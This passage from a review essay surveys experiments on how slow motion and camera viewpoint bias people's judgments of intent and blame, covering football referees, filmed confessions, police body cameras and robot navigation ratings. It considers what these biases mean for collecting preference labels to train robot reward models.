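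Requiring unanimity magnifies small differences in how likely individuals are to convict. If the 12 jurors are independent draws, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 correspond to a 76 percent chance that any one person would convict, because $0.039^{1/12}$ is about 0.76. For 150 unanimous juries in 1,000, the chance is 85 percent. An increase of about nine percentage points in the individual chance therefore almost quadruples the number of unanimous juries.

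The same arithmetic applies when a team keeps only the labels on which all its labellers agree. With three labellers, a shift from 76 to 85 percent would raise the share of comparisons in which all three choose the favoured clip from 44 to 62 percent.

The main weakness of these experiments is that 1,610 people watched only two events, and the effect may be unusually strong or weak for this shooting and this tackle.

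### Harsher cards from referees

Football referees show a yellow card to caution a player and a red card to send one off, and the choice depends partly on how reckless or dangerous the foul was. Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, tested 88 elite referees from five European countries on 60 tackles from real matches. Each referee saw 30 tackles in real time and the other 30 at 0.25x, and the researchers swapped the speeds for half of the referees. The referees watched each clip once and had ten seconds to choose no card, a yellow or a red.

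The researchers compared these answers with the decisions of two former international referees, who could watch every clip repeatedly at both speeds. When the two disagreed, they reached a decision with the chief refereeing officer of UEFA, European football's governing body. The referees being tested matched these decisions on 63 percent of tackles in slow motion and 61 percent in real time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

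The direction of their decisions did change. Spitz and colleagues fitted a model of the form

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{card} \le j)}{P(\text{card} > j)} = \vartheta_j - \beta_{\text{panel}} - \beta_{\text{slow}}$$

where $j$ is either "no card" or "yellow" and $\vartheta_j$ marks the boundary between that decision and the next harsher one. The term $\beta_{\text{panel}}$ depends on what the panel decided, and $\beta_{\text{slow}}$ is 0.90 for a slow clip and zero for a real-time one. The full model also has terms for differences between referees and between tackles. Since $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.5, slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher card by about 2.5. The standard error of 0.21 gives a 95 percent range of roughly 1.6 to 3.7.

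For a typical referee and a typical tackle, the published estimates imply these probabilities:

| Panel's decision | Playback | No card | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Real time | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Yellow | Slow motion | 6% | 81% | 13% |
| Red | Real time | 1% | 58% | 41% |
| Red | Slow motion | under 1% | 37% | 63% |

The rows for yellow-card tackles show how bias can leave accuracy unchanged. The referee agrees with the panel 81 percent of the time at either speed, but the most common mistake changes from letting the player off to sending the player off. A team that checked its labels only by counting agreements with an expert would miss this bias.

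Spitz and colleagues considered whether the panel had relied on slow motion, so that referees watching in slow motion were simply moving towards the panel's view. They rejected this explanation partly because overall agreement didn't rise significantly. But in the rows for red-card tackles, their model implies closer agreement in slow motion, so the panel's own viewing habits may explain some of the pattern. Those habits cannot explain why referees gave harsher cards in slow motion, because that comparison doesn't depend on the panel being right.

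The result implies, roughly, that a referee choosing which of two equally bad tackles looked worse would pick a slowed tackle over a real-time one about 65 percent of the time. This assumes that the referee forms a separate impression of each tackle, with the random variation assumed in the model. The Bradley-Terry formula gives 71 percent for a difference of 0.9 points. The 65 percent figure is lower because each impression has its own random error.

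Spitz and colleagues did not ask the referees about intent. The slowed tackles may have looked more deliberate, more dangerous, or both.

### No overall rise among English officials

Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, did ask about intent, and their result points in the opposite direction. They tested 80 of the 100 professional officials who run matches in England's top two divisions. The officials judged 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The on-field referees had given only a foul for 20 of these, a yellow card for 20 and a red card for 20.

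The officials watched two six-second clips of each incident, one after the other. They rated the contact as light, medium or heavy, judged whether the act was deliberate, and chose a punishment. To test the effect of slow motion, Mather and Breivik compared incidents with both clips in real time to incidents with both clips at 0.25x.

On average, 53.8 percent of judgments were "deliberate" in slow motion and 56.3 percent in real time, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the two camera views of each incident count as independent, the reported test statistic implies a 95 percent range for the effect of slow motion from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 2. An effect on intent as large as the one Spitz and colleagues found on cards would have raised the slow-motion figure above 70 percent, so a small sample is unlikely to explain why the studies differ.

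Slow motion made yellow-card incidents look milder on all three measures, but tended to make red-card incidents look worse. Mather and Breivik concluded that slow motion makes moderate and severe offences easier to tell apart and may help officials.

Two other results make this reading less convincing. In slow motion, ordinary fouls also tended to look worse while yellow-card incidents looked milder, which brought the two closer together. A panel of senior referees later reviewed the incidents, and the officials' decisions matched the panel's 55.4 percent of the time in slow motion and 55.0 percent in real time. If slow motion had given officials a clearer view of severity, agreement would probably have risen more.

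### Stick figures and spectators

The most recent experiments again found that people perceived more intent at lower speeds. *The impact of video speed on intention attribution* (Schütz, Betsch and Plessner, 2026) reports four experiments with 81 to 104 participants each. In the first three, people watched animated stick figures commit a foul in football or hockey, or attack someone with an axe or a gun. Each animation lasted 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds, so the slowest ran at a quarter of the fastest's speed. The fourth experiment used real sports footage.

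In the last three experiments, perceived intent increased roughly linearly as the video slowed. This suggests that a moderate slowdown has a moderate effect and that the effect has no threshold. The second experiment added bystanders to the scene, and the effect of speed depended on how they reacted. The third added crowd noise, but whether the noise was positive or negative didn't affect perceived intent.

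The animations have an advantage over the 2016 shooting footage because they show the effect across several kinds of act. But an animated figure has no original speed, so someone who watches a stick figure swing an axe for two seconds may reasonably think the swing is slow and the attacker has more time to stop. That would be a sensible inference, whereas the supposed bias is a mistake about an action that was really fast. This objection applies less to the experiment with real footage.

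The stick figures are also the closest of these materials to a simulated robot. The results with them suggest that viewers can judge a slower movement as more deliberate without seeing a real person, although the figures had a human shape and performed recognisably human actions.

### Why the results conflict

Mather and Breivik point out that the 2016 tackle experiment used a single clip, shown to non-experts recruited online. They limit their own conclusion to elite officials. Training may well help officials resist an effect that appears in the general public, but this can't explain why the two football studies disagree, because Spitz and colleagues also tested elite referees.

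The choice of incidents explains only part of the conflict. The shooting and the helmet tackle were extreme acts, and severe incidents were among those that looked worse to the English officials in slow motion. But the panel classed 36 of the 60 tackles in the study by Spitz and colleagues as yellow-card offences and only 18 as red. If those tackles had followed the English pattern, slow motion should have made most of them look milder. Spitz and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect depended on severity.

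Differences in analysis are another possible explanation. Mather and Breivik averaged about ten officials' answers to each clip, and criticised the model that Spitz and colleagues used as complex and hard to interpret. The choice of model can affect how large an effect looks, but it probably didn't create this one, because the estimate of 0.90 is more than four times its standard error. Running both analyses on both data sets would show whether the choice of analysis explains the difference.

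The order of the clips may matter more. The referees in the study by Spitz and colleagues alternated between slow and real-time clips, while the English officials watched incidents in blocks of 15 with the same playback pattern. Someone who sees 15 slow incidents in a row may start to judge each against the others, which would hide a shift that affected them all. Alternating between slow and real-time clips would leave the shift visible. Neither team tested this, but it would matter for labelling, where a team may slow every clip in a session or only a few.

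The largest difference is in how the two teams built their clips:

| Study and playback speed | Event shown | Total viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Spitz and colleagues, real time | 3.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Spitz and colleagues, 0.25x | 3.1 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Mather and Breivik, real time | 6 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Mather and Breivik, 0.25x | 1.5 seconds | 12 seconds |

Spitz and colleagues showed the same event at both speeds, so their referees spent four times as long looking at a slowed tackle. The extra time could itself have made the tackle seem worse, for example by letting the referee notice a raised boot. Spitz and colleagues acknowledge that slow motion may have drawn attention to different parts of the picture, and they suggest a follow-up with equal viewing time for both versions.

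Mather and Breivik equalised viewing time by cutting the slow clips down to a second and a half around the contact. They chose this format because it resembles what video officials review. But their slow-motion viewers missed most of the aftermath and most of the build-up, which may show a player chasing an opponent instead of the ball. Slow motion could have increased perceived intent while the missing build-up reduced it, leaving little overall change.

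This seems the most likely explanation, though no experiment has confirmed it. A study could test it by adding a group that watches the three-second tackle four times in real time, for the same 12 seconds as the slow-motion group. If it gave equally harsh cards, viewing time would explain the result better than speed. Repetition might have its own effect, but the comparison would separate slow motion from longer viewing.

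The combined effect still matters in practice. A team that slows a robot clip so that labellers can see a contact will usually let it run longer, as Spitz and colleagues did. If the labelling software instead gives every clip a fixed number of seconds, the slowed clip will show less of the action, as in the English study.

The uniform shift in the model of Spitz and colleagues would cancel when both clips in a pair play slowly. The effect that Mather and Breivik found varied between football incidents, so it would not cancel, and a reward model could learn those differences even though the average effect on intent was close to zero.

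### How well people judge video speed

A labeller could in principle correct for slow motion by working out how fast the event really was. But this requires judging the playback speed, which people do poorly even for ordinary video.

Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, asked people to adjust a clip until it seemed to be playing at its original speed. The clips started at random speeds, and the participants never saw the true speed for comparison. In the first experiment, which had 12 usable participants, the average setting was too fast for all four clips:

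| Scene | Average setting above true speed |
|---|---|
| A man dribbling a football | 3% |
| A walk filmed from the walker's viewpoint | 4% |
| A man jumping | 9% |
| Waves on a shore | 25% |

The videos looked slightly slow at their true speed, and the waves looked very slow. Across all three experiments, the average error ranged from 2 to 32 percent depending on the scene. Neither changing the picture size nor adding a soundtrack made a difference. *If You Are Old, Videos Look Slow* found that older adults tend to judge videos as slower than young adults do.

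In *Time and video speed perception*, Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025) showed 177 people short videos of a woman rolling dice, pouring tea or lighting candles. Each video played at its original speed, 2.3 times slower or 2.3 times faster. On average, people judged the original speed accurately but underestimated both changes, rating the slow videos as about 1.7 times slower than real life and the fast ones as about 1.8 times faster. Sperl's *From slow motion to time lapse* reports that such errors grow as a video departs further from its original speed.

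The two studies got different results for videos at normal speed, probably because they used different tasks. Rossi and colleagues asked people to set a speed by eye, while Steinhof and colleagues asked them to choose between "slow motion", "original speed" and "time lapse" before giving a number. Someone who thinks a video looks 5 percent slow will probably still choose "original speed".

Steinhof and colleagues also asked how long each action had really taken, and some participants' answers were far from the truth. The average estimates, as a percentage of the correct answer, were:

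| Playback | Length of the clip | Length of the real event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times slower | 61% | 134% |
| Original speed | 74% | 83% |
| 2.3 times faster | 103% | 78% |

An action in slow motion seemed to take about 60 percent longer than the same kind of action at its original speed. Speeding up the video had much less effect, and the difference between 83 and 78 percent was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar when people held down a key to reproduce the duration instead of stating it in seconds, except that the fast videos produced significantly shorter estimates than the normal ones.

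People could have estimated the real event's duration by multiplying the clip's apparent length by its apparent speed. For normal and fast videos, this calculation came close to the estimates they gave. For slow videos, it gave roughly the correct duration, but their estimates were about two seconds too long. Their errors in judging length and speed would have cancelled out if they had multiplied the two, so something else must make events in slow motion seem long.

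### Why slow motion might suggest intent

Caruso, Burns and Converse attribute the bias partly to perceived duration. Viewers of slow-motion footage feel that the person had longer to act, and therefore more chance to think. Steinhof and colleagues found that slowed events seem to have taken longer, which supports the first part of this explanation.

It is harder to show that misjudged duration causes the bias. When the 2016 researchers told viewers how much time had really passed, the effect shrank but did not disappear, according to Chicago Booth Review. The viewers still felt that the gunman had more time. Steinhof and colleagues describe a later experiment by Hüttner and colleagues in which stating the playback speed corrected people's estimates of duration but did not remove the increase in perceived intent. If misjudged duration were the whole cause, correcting it should have removed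 the bias.

Defenders of the felt-time account could reply that feeling that a player had time is different from estimating the time in seconds. A viewer can know that a tackle took half a second and still feel that the player had plenty of time to pull out. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because the main evidence for the feeling is then what viewers report in the same questionnaire where they rate intent.

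There is also little evidence that a video's apparent speed directly affects how long it seems to last. Rossi and colleagues found that people who thought videos looked slow did not give systematically different duration estimates. Steinhof and colleagues found only one small correlation between speed and duration judgments, 0.21 in slow motion, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers.

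A post on Mather's research blog, *Carusoa, Burns & Converse (2016)*, proposes that viewers get used to slow motion until it looks normal. A player would then seem to move at normal speed but take four times as long to make a tackle, and so appear to have had plenty of time. In the studies behind this idea, people watched 30 seconds of slow motion, followed by five-second refreshers.

Mather's later experiment with Breivik counts against adaptation as a general explanation. In the slow-motion block, the officials watched 15 incidents for 12 seconds each, or three minutes in all. That should have been enough for them to adapt, yet they did not see more intent overall. In the study by Spitz and colleagues, the playback speed changed after every clip, so the referees had less chance to adapt, yet they judged more harshly in slow motion.

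The psychologist Albert Michotte showed people one shape moving up to another, which then moved off. At normal speeds they saw the first shape launch the second, but when the shapes moved much more slowly, they saw two independent movements. Spitz and colleagues suggest that slow motion similarly disrupts the sense of causation in a tackle, which makes the event seem longer and therefore more planned.

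The experiment did not test any of the steps in this chain. The first step could also have the opposite effect, because a referee might blame the tackler less if the tackle no longer seems to cause the fall.

At least one well-known case went in the opposite direction. *Slow motion in films and video clips* describes slowed footage of police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, after a traffic stop. In slow motion, the violence looked less harmful and King looked more active. A court case has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this came from the speed. Still, people judge more than intent, and slow motion may make a blow look softer.

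### Robot clips and fast playback

None of these experiments used robot or AI-generated video, and no study seems to have isolated the effect of playback speed on ratings of either. The results for people apply only loosely to such video. All the tests of intent involved harmful acts, while most robot labels concern skill. If slow motion makes a robot look more deliberate, raters might judge it more harshly for knocking a cup over but more favourably for setting one down.

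Labellers may also be worse at judging the speed of a robot than of a person. Most people know roughly how fast tea pours, which helps them notice when a video's speed has been changed. A robot arm has no familiar pace, so a slow arm in a sped-up clip may look just like a fast arm in real time.

Fast playback matters in practice because many robots are slow and speeding up their footage saves labelling time. There is less evidence on it than on slow motion, and most of that evidence concerns accuracy. Spitz and colleagues review findings that elite Australian football players made better decisions than less skilled players when footage ran faster than real time, and that training with fast footage improved players' decisions. They also review evidence that assistant referees judged offside less accurately at a faster speed than at a slower one. Choosing a pass and comparing two players' positions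 are different tasks, so a speed that suits one may not suit the other.

In an earlier study by Spitz and colleagues, slow motion helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially at crowded corner kicks, but not which card to give. Football's replay rules make a similar distinction. The same probably applies to robots, so slow motion may help a labeller see whether a gripper touched a glass without helping them judge how careless the robot was.

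Slow motion can only show what the camera recorded. An ordinary camera records 30 frames a second, and quarter-speed playback shows each frame for longer without adding new ones. Steinhof and colleagues filmed at 120 frames a second so that their slow videos would stay smooth. Fast playback can remove information. If software plays an ordinary video at four times normal speed by showing every fourth frame, a contact that appears in only three consecutive frames has a one in four chance of being skipped entirely.

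Playback speed harms training most when it depends on the robot's pace. Suppose one robot folds a pair of shorts in 30 seconds and another makes exactly the same movements in 60. If software compresses both attempts to 15 seconds, the clips will look identical, and labellers can only call a tie or guess. A reward model that sums rewards over the original recordings would then learn not to penalize the extra 30 seconds. If both clips instead play at four times normal speed, they last 7.5 and 15 seconds, and labellers can see which robot is faster.

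## Experiments on camera viewpoint

Teams that train robots to move among people often judge the robots' routes using a top-down view, which fits the whole route into one picture but isn't how pedestrians see a robot. In several recent experiments, people watched the same robot from above and from a pedestrian's position. These experiments come closest to measuring how viewpoint affects preference labels. Research on filmed confessions and police cameras has involved many more people, but they judged coercion and intent rather than skill.

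### One robot, three observers

In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a virtual reality (VR) headset to show 24 people a robot driving between two groups of pedestrians walking towards each other. Participants watched from above, from the viewpoint of the pedestrian nearest the robot's path, or from that of the group member farthest from it. The robot passed 0.95 metres from the nearer pedestrian and 2.53 metres from the farther one.

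The robot followed one of two routes. A conventional planner produced a smooth route, while software trained by reinforcement learning changed lanes earlier. In a third version, the robot followed the learned route but slowed down and nodded its head as it approached. Everyone saw all nine combinations of view and behaviour. After each one, they rated the robot on four favourable words, such as "friendly", and four unfavourable ones, such as "creepy". The researchers called the two averages sociability and disturbance. Each cell gives sociability first, then disturbance, on a seven-point scale:

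| View | Conventional route | Learned route | Learned route with nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 3.90 / 2.39 | 3.99 / 2.31 | 3.99 / 2.07 |
| Far pedestrian | 3.96 / 2.29 | 4.00 / 1.92 | 4.71 / 2.47 |
| Near pedestrian | 3.15 / 2.80 | 3.50 / 2.51 | 4.48 / 2.91 |

Averaged over the three behaviours, disturbance was rated 2.7 from the near pedestrian's viewpoint, significantly higher than the 2.3 from above and the 2.2 from the far pedestrian's viewpoint. Sociability was rated 0.25 points lower from the near pedestrian's viewpoint than from above. That difference was not significant, but 24 people are too few to rule out a real difference of that size.

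Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sociability scores from top-down simulations are not valid for people on the ground. In their study, people watching from above rated the robot about as disturbing as the far pedestrian did, so an engineer who sets the passing distance using a top-down view may choose one that suits people two and a half metres away.

A shift that is the same in every top-down clip cancels out of preference labels, but the effect of the robot's nod does not, because it depends on the viewpoint. Nodding added 0.98 points of sociability for the near pedestrian and 0.71 for the far one, but nothing from above. If ratings follow a bell curve and people judge each clip separately, about 68 percent of near pedestrians would prefer the nodding robot, while people watching from above would split evenly. A reward model trained on the top-down labels would therefore not learn to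 reward the nod. The robot also slows to 60 percent of its normal speed while nodding, so any reward for speed would discourage it.

The same calculation gives a smaller difference for the two routes. About 58 percent of nearby pedestrians would prefer the learned route to the conventional one, compared with 52 percent of people watching from above.

These figures are rough. The researchers tested whether the nod helped each pedestrian, but not whether its benefit differed between views. For the far pedestrian, the p-value in the paper's table is 0.047, but the gain is described as not significant in the text. The behaviour was also not exactly the same in every view, because the robot aimed its nod at whoever was watching, and a viewer looking down from above does not correspond to anyone in the scene.

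Agrawal and colleagues used ratings because a choice between two routes doesn't show whether either is acceptable. This is a fair criticism of preference labels in general, since a labeller can prefer the less creepy of two robots and still not want to walk past it.

VR may also change how safe a robot seems. *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026) compared people's reactions to an automated factory vehicle in VR and in reality, using the same three paths. Safety ratings were 0.7 points lower in VR, but people ranked the paths in the same order in both settings. VR may therefore be more reliable for comparing paths than for deciding whether one is safe enough.

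### Preference labels from three views

In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) collected preference labels from 31 people. Each person compared the same 25 pairs of robot routes in three formats, presented in random order: in VR from the viewpoint of a person standing in the room, in ordinary video from the same viewpoint, and in top-down video.

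A person's choices in any two views agreed on 67 to 69 percent of pairs, on average. De Heuvel and colleagues concluded that preferences change with the display and that teams should keep the display consistent. However, nobody labelled the same view twice, and people often change their answers even when the display stays the same. If someone picks their favourite of two routes with probability $p$ in every view, two sets of answers agree with probability

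$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Labellers who were right about their own preferences 81 percent of the time ($p = 0.81$) would have produced 69 percent agreement, the observed rate, even if the view had no effect.

The pattern of agreement also looks like noise. If viewpoint caused most of the disagreement, labels from VR and ordinary first-person video should have matched especially well, because both use the same viewpoint. They agreed on 68.6 percent of pairs, while VR and the top-down video agreed on 69.2 percent.

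The changes seemed to follow a pattern, which noise alone would not explain. When people chose differently in VR and on video, the route they chose on video tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes passed closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because they had not controlled how the two routes in each pair differed.

They then trained a robot on each set of labels. Each reward model learned from 775 labels of the same pairs. Its score had a fifth of the weight in the robot's training, and the ordinary task reward had the rest. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated trips. A smaller area under the path means a straighter route.

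| Source of labels | Path length | Closest distance to person | Area under the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR | 4.9 m | 1.33 m | 2.2 m² |
| Top-down video | 4.9 m | 1.20 m | 1.8 m² |
| First-person video | 5.4 m | 1.28 m | 3.4 m² |
| No preference labels | 4.9 m | 1.25 m | 2.1 m² |

The robot trained on top-down labels drove straighter than the one trained in VR and passed 13 centimetres closer to the person. This matches the direction of the shift in people's choices and would be expected if a close pass looks less disturbing from above.

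People tended to prefer straighter routes on first-person video than in VR, yet the robot trained on the first-person labels took the most roundabout routes of all. Training is partly random, and the researchers report only one robot for each view. The 1,000 trips measure how that robot behaves, but not how a second one trained on the same labels would. Training several robots on each set of labels would show how much of the difference came from the view.

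Participants felt more confident in their judgments in VR than with either video, and 81 percent ranked VR first for usefulness. These ratings are good reason to expect participants to prefer VR, but they aren't evidence that their labels were more accurate.

Researchers still use top-down video to collect human judgments. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of driving trajectories in seven traffic scenarios, all shown as simplified top-down animations. The researchers chose this view to give people the same information as the ranking software. This makes the comparison fair, but agreement between people and software can't show whether either would choose the same trajectory from inside the car.

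### Confessions filmed from three angles

Psychologists have studied camera viewpoint for longer in police interrogations, which police in many countries film from behind the interrogator, with the camera on the suspect. Lassiter and Irvine (1986), in *Videotaped Confessions*, tested whether this angle makes a confession look more voluntary. They staged an interrogation in which a detective accuses a woman of shoplifting and she eventually confesses, and filmed it with three cameras at once. Twenty-four students, eight per camera, each watched one recording and rated how much the detective had coerced her.

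A later review by Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2001), also called *Videotaped Confessions*, gives the average coercion ratings on a nine-point scale. They were 3.13 with the camera on the suspect, 4.75 with both people equally visible and 6.75 with the camera on the detective. Participants in all three groups were about equally confident, so those who couldn't see the suspect's face don't seem to have felt they were guessing.

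With eight people in a group, one person answering 9 instead of 1 changes the group's average by one point. The trend was statistically significant, but small studies that find an effect often overestimate its size. In a later experiment with 172 participants and three other crimes, the gap between the suspect-focus and equal-focus recordings was 13 percent of the scale's range, compared with 20 percent in 1986.

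The larger experiments also included audio recordings and written transcripts, which have no camera angle, so we can see which video's ratings differ from the rest. The table gives average ratings of how voluntary the confession was. The 362 people in the second experiment rated the confession after discussing it in small groups.

| Format | 172 participants | 362 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Video, camera on suspect | 17.3 | 21.0 |
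| Video, both equally visible | 14.3 | 19.7 |
| Video, camera on detective | – | 18.5 |
| Audio | 14.8 | 19.3 |
| Transcript | 15.4 | 19.3 |

Ratings for the equal-focus video were close to those for audio and text, while the suspect-focus video made the confession seem more voluntary. This effect is called camera perspective bias, the tendency to attribute more control or intent to the person the camera makes most visible. Police in New Zealand adopted equal-focus recording as national policy in the early 1990s, based only on the 1986 experiment.

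Audio and text are useful baselines, but they may not be accurate. A transcript, for example, leaves out both a threatening gesture and a frightened face. To find out which camera view leads to better judgments, researchers need a case where they know what happened.

For *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions* (2002), Lassiter, Geers and colleagues staged a shortened version of the trial of Bradley Page, an American student convicted of killing his girlfriend largely because of a confession that several experts consider false. The staged trial lasted about three hours, including a half-hour confession, and 205 adults and students gave individual verdicts. When the camera focused on Page, 31 percent found him guilty, compared with 15 percent when he and his interrogator were equally visible.

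That difference multiplies the odds of a guilty verdict by about 2.5. In the study by Spitz and colleagues, slow motion multiplied the odds of a harsher card by roughly the same amount. The match is coincidental, but it suggests that camera angle can matter as much as playback speed. Warnings from the judge did not remove the camera-angle effect.

In a second experiment, 42 adults watched either the equal-focus version or one with the camera on the interrogator. Forty percent of those who watched the equal-focus version judged Page guilty, compared with 5 percent of those who watched the interrogator-focus version. If Page was innocent, focusing on the interrogator led to more accurate verdicts. Lassiter and colleagues found the same pattern with the case of Peter Reilly. A court overturned Reilly's conviction after new evidence showed he could not have been the killer.

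In both cases the confession was probably or certainly false, which gave an advantage to the view that makes a confession look coerced. With a guilty suspect who confessed freely, the same view might lead jurors to the wrong verdict, a limit that Lassiter and colleagues acknowledge. An angle that improves judgments on one set of cases may do so only by pushing everyone towards the answer that is right for that set.

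All these interrogations were re-enactments. Lassiter, Ware and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of the Camera Perspective Bias in Authentic Videotaped Interrogations*, found the bias with real police recordings as well. In one of two experiments, they edited an equal-focus recording into one version that focused on the suspect and another that focused on the interrogator. The interrogation and the camera position were the same in both versions, so the result suggests that the bias depends at least partly on who is on screen.

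### Why the visible person gets more credit

Visual salience is how much something stands out to the eye. One explanation of the bias is that people notice more of what the more salient person does, and so see that person as the cause of what happens. Another is that they notice both people's actions equally but remember more of what the salient person did.

To separate the two, Lassiter and colleagues recorded what people noticed while they watched. They filmed a conversation between two students who asked the same number of questions, and gave 104 viewers a button for each student, to press whenever that student did something meaningful. The viewers pressed more often for the student the camera favoured, and also rated that student as having more influence over the conversation.

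In a later experiment with 221 people, half counted backwards aloud as they watched, which makes it hard to store memories. They recalled 9.5 details on average, compared with 12.6 for the others. But counting didn't reliably change the camera's effect on their judgments, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from memory. Counting should also have made careful reasoning harder, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on that either.

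The link between button presses and judgments was only a correlation. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three experiments that interfered with perception directly. Before watching a confession, participants saw a photograph of the apparent victim. Some then held the victim's image in mind throughout the video, while others repeated an eight-digit number to themselves. Picturing something uses some of the same mental resources as seeing, so if the bias comes from perception, only the first task should disrupt it, and that is what the researchers found.

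The two tasks also differ in that thinking about a victim, unlike thinking about a number, could change how someone feels about a suspect. Picturing a neutral object would have been a useful comparison. Still, the counting and imagery experiments have different weaknesses, and both suggest that the viewpoint effect arises in perception.

If the bias arises while labellers are watching, they may be unable to correct it afterwards by thinking harder, because they would have to work out what they would have noticed from another angle.

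### Body cameras and dash cameras

A police officer's body camera films what is in front of the officer but shows little of the officer, while a dashboard camera can show the officer's whole body. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in eight experiments, usually by asking viewers to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that someone had acted intentionally.

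The first experiment used footage of real police incidents, including two shootings. The 250 viewers gave average intent ratings of 5.10 for body camera footage and 5.61 for dash camera footage. They also assigned less blame and recommended less punishment after watching the body camera version. In the next two experiments, cameras in both positions filmed the same staged incident, in which one person bumped into another. Intent ratings were again lower for body camera footage, at 2.66 versus 3.25 in the second experiment and 2.79 versus 3.58 in the third.

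Across all eight experiments, the correlation between camera type and perceived intent was 0.30, with a 95 percent range of 0.21 to 0.38. If ratings follow a bell curve and the groups are the same size, a randomly chosen viewer of the more revealing footage would rate intent higher than a randomly chosen viewer of the body camera footage about 67 percent of the time.

Turner and colleagues considered two explanations. Body camera viewers might take the wearer's side because they see events from the wearer's viewpoint, or they might judge the wearer's actions as less intentional because the footage shows less of the wearer.

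Two experiments tested the first explanation and did not support it. Asking people to imagine themselves in the officer's position did not significantly change their ratings or the gap between cameras. Reading that the officer had injured an innocent person also made no significant difference, although viewers who had taken the officer's side should have been especially keen to avoid blame in that case. The gap was larger for the harmful outcome (0.47 points against 0.23), as this explanation predicts, and an experiment with 260 people could have missed a modest effect.

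To test the second explanation, the researchers filmed people doing simple things on purpose, such as tipping over a cup or kicking a bin. Some body camera videos hid the wearer's body and others showed the arms or feet. In one experiment, the researchers also added the wearer's name and photograph to the video that hid the body.

| What viewers saw | 308 participants | 425 participants |
|---|---|---|
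| Body camera, wearer hidden | 4.97 | 5.42 |
| Body camera, wearer hidden, with name and photograph | – | 5.48 |
| Body camera, arms or feet visible | 6.46 | 6.58 |
| Dash camera | 6.40 | 6.61 |

The difference between body and dash cameras disappeared when viewers could see the wearer's limbs. Showing viewers the wearer's name and photograph had almost no effect, although these also drew attention to the wearer. Turner and colleagues suggest that a moving arm, unlike a photograph, gives clues about how the action unfolded and what the wearer was thinking.

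This makes the result look less like a bias. If a cup falls over and no hand is visible, a careful viewer should be less sure that someone tipped it on purpose. The lower ratings may come from missing evidence as much as from reduced salience. Since every action in these videos was intentional, the views that showed the limbs also produced more accurate answers. In the simulated Page trial, showing more of the suspect probably made judgments less accurate.

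The researchers also changed the camera's position, mounting it on the wearer's chest to hide the body and on the left shoulder to show the limbs. They filmed each version separately with rehearsed movements. Blurring or cropping out the arms in a single recording would have been a better test, because the camera position and movements would have stayed the same.

Turner and colleagues also measured how much of the time the person was visible in all 26 videos from their experiments. This share predicted intent ratings, and once they accounted for it, the type of camera no longer did. Their estimate implies that ratings are 1.45 points higher when the person is always visible than when the person is never visible. In 393 police videos they found online, the officer was visible for an average of 37 percent of body camera footage and 54 percent of dash camera footage. By their estimate, the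 difference between those averages would change intent ratings by only about a quarter of a point.

Nobody has explained the result of the last experiment. All 203 participants, who were eligible for jury duty in Illinois, read a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then crashed. Some also watched a video of the incident.

| Evidence | Perceived intent | Would charge the officer with assault |
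|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73% |
| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 49% |
| Report and dash camera | 3.63 | 71% |

People who only read the report saw the least intent in the officer's actions but were the most willing to charge the officer. Turner and colleagues had expected them to see more intent than people who watched the body camera video. Judgments of intent only weakly predicted whether someone would bring charges. The researchers suggest that readers may have imagined the event differently from how it looked on video.

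Both videos led people to see more intent than the written report did, which complicates any claim that body cameras make people underestimate intent. The experiment shows that the cameras lead to different judgments, but not which of them is biased.

Police footage can also mislead people about distance. Boivin, Gendron and colleagues (2017), in *The body-worn camera perspective bias*, randomly assigned students and police candidates to watch a staged police shooting from a body camera or a surveillance camera. The angle significantly affected only the police candidates' views on whether the officer had acted appropriately. Candidates who watched the body camera footage judged the officer more harshly, according to Pyo, Marteache and Maxfield (2023), in *Experiment on camera perspective bias in videos of police-citizen encounters*.

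Misjudged distance may explain why this result appears to contradict the finding that body cameras make viewers more lenient. People who watched the body camera footage thought the suspect was farther from the officer. A suspect who seems farther away looks less threatening, which makes the shooting harder to justify. A wide-angle lens could cause this mistake because it makes everything in the picture look smaller and therefore farther away. A follow-up, *Explaining the Body-Worn Camera Perspective Bias* (Boivin, Faubert and colleagues, 2020), reports that inexperienced viewers found distance hard to estimate from body camera footage.

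So the same camera can make an officer's act look less intentional and less appropriate. Students' judgments didn't change significantly, which may mean that trained viewers rely more on distance and are misled more when the video distorts it. That would be a concern for robotics teams who assume expert labellers are less affected by how a clip is presented.

### Judging a machine's success

The camera perspective bias affects how people divide responsibility between two people. There is less reason to expect it when a robot stacks cups alone, because nobody shares responsibility with the robot. The bias seems more likely when a robot works with a person. Suppose they carry a table together and the person makes a mistake that causes the table to hit a door frame. If the camera shows mainly the robot, labellers may blame the robot, and the reward model would then learn to penalise whatever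 the robot was doing.

Salience could also widen the gap between the labels for good and bad clips if people give a highly visible robot more credit for success and more blame for failure. Nobody seems to have tested this with robot clips. The football study by Mather and Breivik found no significant difference between wide and tight angles, so changing the shot doesn't always change people's judgments.

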